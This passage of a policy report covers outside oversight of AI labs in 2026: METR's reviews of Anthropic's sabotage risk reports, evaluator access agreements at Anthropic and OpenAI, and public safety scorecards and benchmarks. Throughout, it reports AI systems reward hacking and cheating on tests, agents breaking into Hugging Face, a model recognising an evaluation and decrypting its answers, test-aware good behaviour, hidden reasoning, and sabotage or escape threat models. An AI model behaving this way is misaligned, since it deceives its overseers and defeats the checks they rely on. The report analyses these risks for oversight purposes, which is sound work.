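The accord gives government evaluators no role, but private auditors cannot replace them. An auditor who works for one company cannot easily compare it with its rivals and may lack the government's intelligence on threats. Someone also has to judge whether the auditors are competent. CAISI could do much of this if it had more staff and the legal authority to see the auditors' work.

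For now, the two schemes are barely connected. The NSA may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an auditor has no right to see them. The auditor reports to the company's board, which does not have to share the report with the NSA. An auditor could therefore approve a company's safeguards without knowing that the NSA considered the model unusually dangerous. The NSA could also test a model without learning that an auditor had found its safeguards broken. The White House could ask the six companies to let the NSA and auditors share their findings in confidence. This would not require a new law or the publication of a classified test.

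## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR was already checking Anthropic's risk arguments about a year before six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. At first its staff worked mainly from documents and answers that Anthropic sent them. By October 2026, six METR staff had office space and laptops at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI agreed to let in METR and three other groups.

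### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a detailed argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might face later. It was released with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. The report considered nine ways a model could set up a later disaster, such as hiding flaws in software, corrupting the training data of its successors, or escaping to run on its own. It also argued more broadly that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

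According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

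METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubt was about hidden reasoning, because a model may be able to act on a bad intention without writing it down, especially if its training has penalised it for writing such things. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known this before METR asked.

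METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The reviewers expected the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. They had also caught it cheating on METR's own tasks more often than its predecessor, though they had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

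Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, on how well the model could carry out a secret side task, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments contained undetected errors.

The next review, published in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modestly better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

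In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR also noted that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, they could all have put the chance at 40%. The survey's title and opening line also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

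METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use provides reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but that evidence isn't available when a lab is deciding whether to release a model. METR's reviews came too late for that decision anyway. The first appeared five months after Opus 4 went on sale.

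METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on misalignment (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the October review questioned the company's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. METR has now accepted Anthropic's main conclusion at least four times, with reservations. The reviews alone are not enough to tell whether this is because the risk was low or because METR is too lenient.

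### The September pledges

A reviewer who works from a risk report can test its reasoning but will mostly learn about what the lab thought worth mentioning. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on 12 September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. By then, details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people in the field.

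Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. On 14 October, METR set out its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

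### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

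METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This may help METR get more interviews than it did in 2025, when an open call for volunteers produced only one.

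METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes much the same categories as grounds for redaction. Both could be true, since METR's staff might come across restricted information in a meeting or a shared document. Excluding architecture could matter for safety as well as for competition. If Anthropic built a model that did more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, METR would have good reason to want to know how it worked.

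Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings. It had that right over the March and May reviews but did not use it. METR can also explain what kind of information Anthropic has removed, and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Its policy against cutting unfavourable results would not stop Anthropic from withholding approval for the whole report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. It is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

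### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI has also presented the work as helping to meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

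The agreement with Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will give the team selected models, including unreleased ones, versions saved during training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish two reports.

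*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating. Zvi reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. Covering those decisions would be valuable because the pilot could find that the tests are good without showing whether OpenAI acts on the results.

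METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and a grader rewards it for success, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the investigation is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring than the one METR and Redwood Research did over the summer, but have not settled its scope.

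Goodfire develops tools for studying what happens inside a model as it computes. It will use them to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Zvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an independent check.

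OpenAI is supplying Apollo and Transluce with the computing power for their tests, so both depend on the company for a large part of the cost.

### Redaction and attestation at OpenAI

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer exercise. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose redactions.

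Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says a monitor was off for a week and Apollo finds the gap in the logs, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

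The rule has a decent justification, since employees may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI the most control where the records are worst, and poor records are themselves a warning sign. California's lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to decline.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment from AI companies | OpenAI chose all four and can approve the members of some teams; it supplies computing power to Apollo and Transluce |
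| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and researchers, agreed separately with each assessor |
| What may they publish? | Findings without prior approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information; Apollo's use of staff interviews needs attestation or other evidence |
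| What follows a bad result? | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI's agreements do not provide it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation.

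Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely matches other reports.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

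Four months with training records and unreleased models is far more than the few days outside testers often get, and a narrow scope can improve an investigation. Zvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That omission is probably more serious than the lack of access to Slack. The failures in July came largely from missed warnings and unmonitored tests, and an assessor could study a training run for months without learning whether the company now handles such warnings better.

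### The dismissed researchers

In late October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the reviewers' technical point of contact. According to Zvi, OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* covers the dismissals alongside the resignation of David Robinson, the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card, who said that the labs were not being nearly careful enough.

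Korbak has since called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to far more, and said nobody had a good answer.

The public does not know exactly what the three shared, so it cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. A company that invites in outsiders must be able to enforce some confidentiality rules. But employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now decide it is safest to tell assessors only what is in the documents.

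OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help here because the people on it know they have permission to talk. It does less for an engineer who has noticed something wrong but is not on the list. A written promise from OpenAI not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions honestly would help more, particularly if it covered private conversations of the kind METR has asked for.

### Six people in a large lab

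Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed Anthropic's arrangement but doubted that METR could cover the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people who also have to design their own evaluations will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he warns that no press release will mention what they miss. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive in the same article, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

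Krell's worry depends on how common the problems are. If a problem appears in a share q of a lab's records and evaluators read n records at random, their chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A random sample of 1,300 transcripts, about as many as the Hugging Face reviewers received, has a 73% chance of including a problem that appears in 1 in 1,000 transcripts, but only a 1.3% chance if the problem appears in 1 in 100,000. The formula assumes that the lab does not choose the sample.

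Evaluators can use AI to search far more records than they could read, though the Hugging Face reviewers found their AI unreliable. The better answer to Krell is that evaluators inside a lab can ask the person who ran a test what went wrong with it, instead of searching at random. Von Arx similarly says of interviews that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR's freedom to talk to Anthropic's staff is therefore more valuable than a few extra evaluators would be, and the restrictions at OpenAI hinder evaluators more than they first appear to.

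### Choosing the evaluators

Both companies choose who evaluates them, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. A lab can benefit even from choosing a good evaluator, if that evaluator studies something other than the lab's worst problem. It can also offer more generous terms to whichever group has been easier to work with. METR's May review is fairly good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab severely and be invited back with more access. But that review accepted the lab's conclusion, and a finding of high risk would have tested the relationship more.

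Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. He later joined Anthropic and, with Bowman and two others, wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025.

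These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Evaluators who have worried about AI catastrophes for years may be too quick to predict one, while those who share friends and funders with a lab's founders may judge the lab too leniently. An old grant to a parent organisation is weak evidence of either bias. Personal connections are a more serious concern, because evaluators may not want to embarrass someone they know.

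A lab could offset such ties by adding a second evaluator from a different background. Faculty might serve that purpose at Anthropic, although Faculty's parent, Accenture, is a large consulting firm with its own commercial interests.

### Trade secrets

Labs worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Information about how a lab trains its models can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk, so labs and evaluators argue about redactions. During the summer exercise, OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site and did not let them take the devices it issued out of the building. OpenAI's new agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

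Theft is also a risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they did not reach anything sensitive. But an organisation that holds several labs' secrets will be an attractive target, and METR has a much smaller security budget than the labs do.

A METR investigation at Anthropic shows how much the public can lose through these secrets. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought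 the findings suggested that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

The terms of that investigation allowed Anthropic to redact anything that was not public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of the report, Anthropic did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

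Anthropic's reason for the cuts is reasonable, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race between labs more dangerous. METR was at least able to say which kinds of evidence were missing. But the cuts seem to go beyond customer data, privileged information and architecture, the categories Anthropic named in October. This may be because the investigation began before Anthropic announced those terms. If the new terms allow equally broad cuts, they are broader than "narrowly defined" suggests. A second group, perhaps at CAISI or UK AISI, could review the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR.

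### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both work on site, see internal records, and get to know the institution over time. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of experience.

METR differs from bank examiners even more in legal power than in numbers. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank pays fees to the regulator but cannot choose its examiners or send them away. If they find serious problems, the regulator can order the bank to change its practices, fine it, or remove its managers. METR cannot compel anyone at Anthropic to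 answer a question. Anthropic can keep parts of its systems closed to METR, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR can publish its findings and complain publicly about redactions. Publicity can put pressure on a company, especially one that has just sold shares to the public, but it works slowly and depends on people paying attention.

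Supervisors with legal powers can still use them too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that its own supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. METR might see a danger sooner and say so, but if its warning came a week before a major release, Anthropic could disagree and launch the model on schedule.

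## Published scorecards of models and companies

METR's staff can look closely at Anthropic, but they can't tell a government department whether Claude is a safer purchase than Gemini. For that, someone has to judge several labs or models in the same way and publish the results. Several organisations already do this, mostly with only the access the public has. Some test models, while others grade companies, largely by reading what the companies have published.

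### Scores for models

Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. The tracker rates models by testing them and does not judge the companies behind them. It covers 17 benchmarks, on subjects from manipulative design to ideological bias, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to do this when they broke into Hugging Face. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

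Another benchmark measures prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Gray Swan compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One Google model did very badly on cheating and another came first on prompt injection, so a buyer would learn very little from a single average for Google and more from the separate rates.

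The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs another test of cheating, CheatBench, with quite different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 was the most honest model tested but still cheated 11% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Grok cheated 78% of the time. Any OpenAI model on the list must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, far more than 0.8%, though it would have been older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

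UK AISI's July results also favoured Anthropic over OpenAI, with all three OpenAI models cheating more often than either Anthropic model. On hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI may have trained this behaviour out of its newer models after the Hugging Face attack, or Gray Swan's scenarios may happen to be ones those models handle well.

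The testers also define cheating differently. CheatBench counts copying a competitor's work as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked for agents that skipped verification steps or tampered with the functions that evaluate them. Rates can therefore be compared only within the same test.

The research organisation FAR.AI rates safeguards instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past each model's defences. The cost varied more than a hundredfold among four models tested in July. The leaderboard comes closer to rating the product because it includes the filters around the model.

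### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

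No company got better than a C+. On a 4.3-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because it missed the higher grade by 0.02 points. Anthropic's score was almost the same as the 2.64 it got in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

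The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the experts thought a company mediocre or that some thought it good and others terrible. Two of the indicators also have little to do with how safely a company works. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A lab could disagree with that call and still test its models carefully.

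SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria have different weights, but their four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance) count equally. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%.

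The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. This result is useful to regulators because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

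A framework that scores well may still be badly designed or ignored. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the 2025 score for Anthropic applies to a framework the company replaced in February.

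Stanford's index instead measures how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, but none for the size of its training data, which it keeps secret for commercial reasons.

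IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's high score does not show that its models are hard to misuse, and IBM does not compete at the frontier. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a company's openness does not determine how good its models are. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall is probably real, since a few companies stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, but the researchers had also made several indicators harder to meet.

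### Where the raters agree

Six companies appear on at least three of the company scorecards. The table includes an older scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), which had explicit weights for seven categories.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
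| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 35 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not rated | 1% | 32 |

The raters agree more than would be expected given their methods. The first five companies make ten pairs, and each of the other three scorecards ranks nine of those pairs in the same order as the Future of Life Institute does. Random rankings would agree on about five. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described specific threats in more detail and Google's relied more on discretionary wording. The other raters also gave credit for research and other work outside the companies' frameworks, which helped Google.

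However, the scorecards are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. All four scorecards rely heavily on the same public documents, so a company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well on all of them. DeepSeek ranked above xAI and Meta on the transparency scorecard, which isn't about safety, partly because it published its model's weights. It ranked last or near last on the others.

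The evidence against xAI is stronger than the evidence in favor of any company, because it comes from both model tests and company assessments. xAI's Grok models cheated very often on both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench, and reviewers who had read only the company's documents also rated it poorly. Agreement between a model test and a company assessment is stronger evidence than agreement between two assessments that share their sources.

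### How the weights choose the winner

When labs' overall scores are close, their order can depend on how the rater combines the scores for each criterion. Suppose lab A scores 80 for testing its models and 40 for securing them, while lab B scores 60 and 55. If the two criteria count equally, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If security counts for 70%, A's score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 and B's is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 55 = 56.5, so B leads. Both weightings are reasonable, but B leads whenever security counts for more than about 57%.

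In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depended on the weight given to governance. Anthropic scored 49% for governance and OpenAI 35%, but OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks. Governance counted for 25% of the total. If it had counted for less than about 19%, with the other three areas sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would have come first.

The Future of Life Institute does not fix weights within a domain, so each expert decides what matters. This lets an expert judge that one severe failing outweighs several minor strengths, but a company can't work out exactly why it got a C, and a new panel might grade the same evidence differently. SaferAI publishes its weights and the reasoning behind all 780 of its scores. Its judgements may be no better, but a reader who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate.

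### Who pays the raters

Gray Swan has the clearest commercial conflict of interest. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and has raised $40 million from investors. It offers labs findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" on its web page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI's model came first for honesty. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, since the companies whose debt they rate usually pay them.

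Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. The results partly support this. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, and its model had the worst score for prompt injection. Google DeepMind and xAI are customers too, and their models ranked at the bottom for cheating. Still, OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if someone with no connection to the company repeated the test.

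The Future of Life Institute does not need the labs' money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk was an early donor, but his company xAI still received an F. Any bias is more likely to come from the institute's campaigning, and it tries to limit that bias by having outsiders assign the grades.

SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this. A framework written with help from the people who chose the criteria will naturally tend to meet them, so the high score is not necessarily favouritism. Even so, a government would not want its auditors to rate frameworks they had helped write.

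Stanford's index is a university project, and one of its researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and he had no further part in the work. A different weakness of academic raters is that companies can ignore them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to compile the information on six companies, including Anthropic, themselves.

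### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much of its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This makes public benchmarks hard to trust. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged much further behind on private tests than on public ones. The private tests may just be harder, but without the training data an outsider can't tell whether the gap comes from that or from overlap with the public tests.

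A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. In UK AISI's experiments, searching the web for solutions was one of the most common ways of cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a more elaborate case that Anthropic described in March 2026. While answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers.

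This kind of cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and a rater has to read the transcripts to notice it. Asking the model doesn't work well, since UK AISI found that models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. NIST has warned evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks, because models may have learned in training to exploit them.

A more worrying problem for safety ratings is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would otherwise. In 2025 Joe Needham and four colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2, are probably better at this.

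Nobody knows how much this affects Gray Swan's figures. A model that didn't cheat because it recognised the test would get the same score as one that never cheats. Labs can look inside the model for signs of recognition. Most public raters lack the white-box access to do this, but they can make their tests more realistic. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first noticed the cheating that led to CheatBench while giving agents real freelance projects, which are presumably harder to recognise as tests than artificial puzzles.

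Even a realistic test may not match how a particular customer uses the model. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so two customers with different instructions could see different cheating rates from the same model. The Future of Life Institute admits that its benchmarks miss many real harms, including suicides that families have blamed on chatbots. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

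### What a clean record proves

A model can pass every run of a test and still have a dangerous failure rate. Suppose it does something harmful with probability p on each run, and a tester sees no failures in 300 independent runs. The chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

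Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, they would cost about $5 million, or half of CAISI's annual appropriation. Most tests are much cheaper, but a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high when a failure could kill many people.

The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 runs are 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester has only 25 independent results. The true failure rate across all such scenarios could then be as high as 11%. Real models vary from run to run, so the effective number of independent results is somewhere between 25 and 300. New scenarios are usually more informative than repeats.

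Even a low cheating rate also makes cheating likely over many opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%". If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 0.8%, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. For Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, the chance would be 98%. The scorecard shows a large difference between the two models, but anyone who gives either one that many opportunities should expect to have to check its work.

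Attackers make this worse because they can keep trying. In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and hosted by UK AISI, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that, on a selected set of attacks, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases after one query and in nearly all cases after ten. A score for resistance to attack therefore means little unless the rater gives the number of attempts, as Gray Swan does with its limit of 15.

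### Old grades for new models

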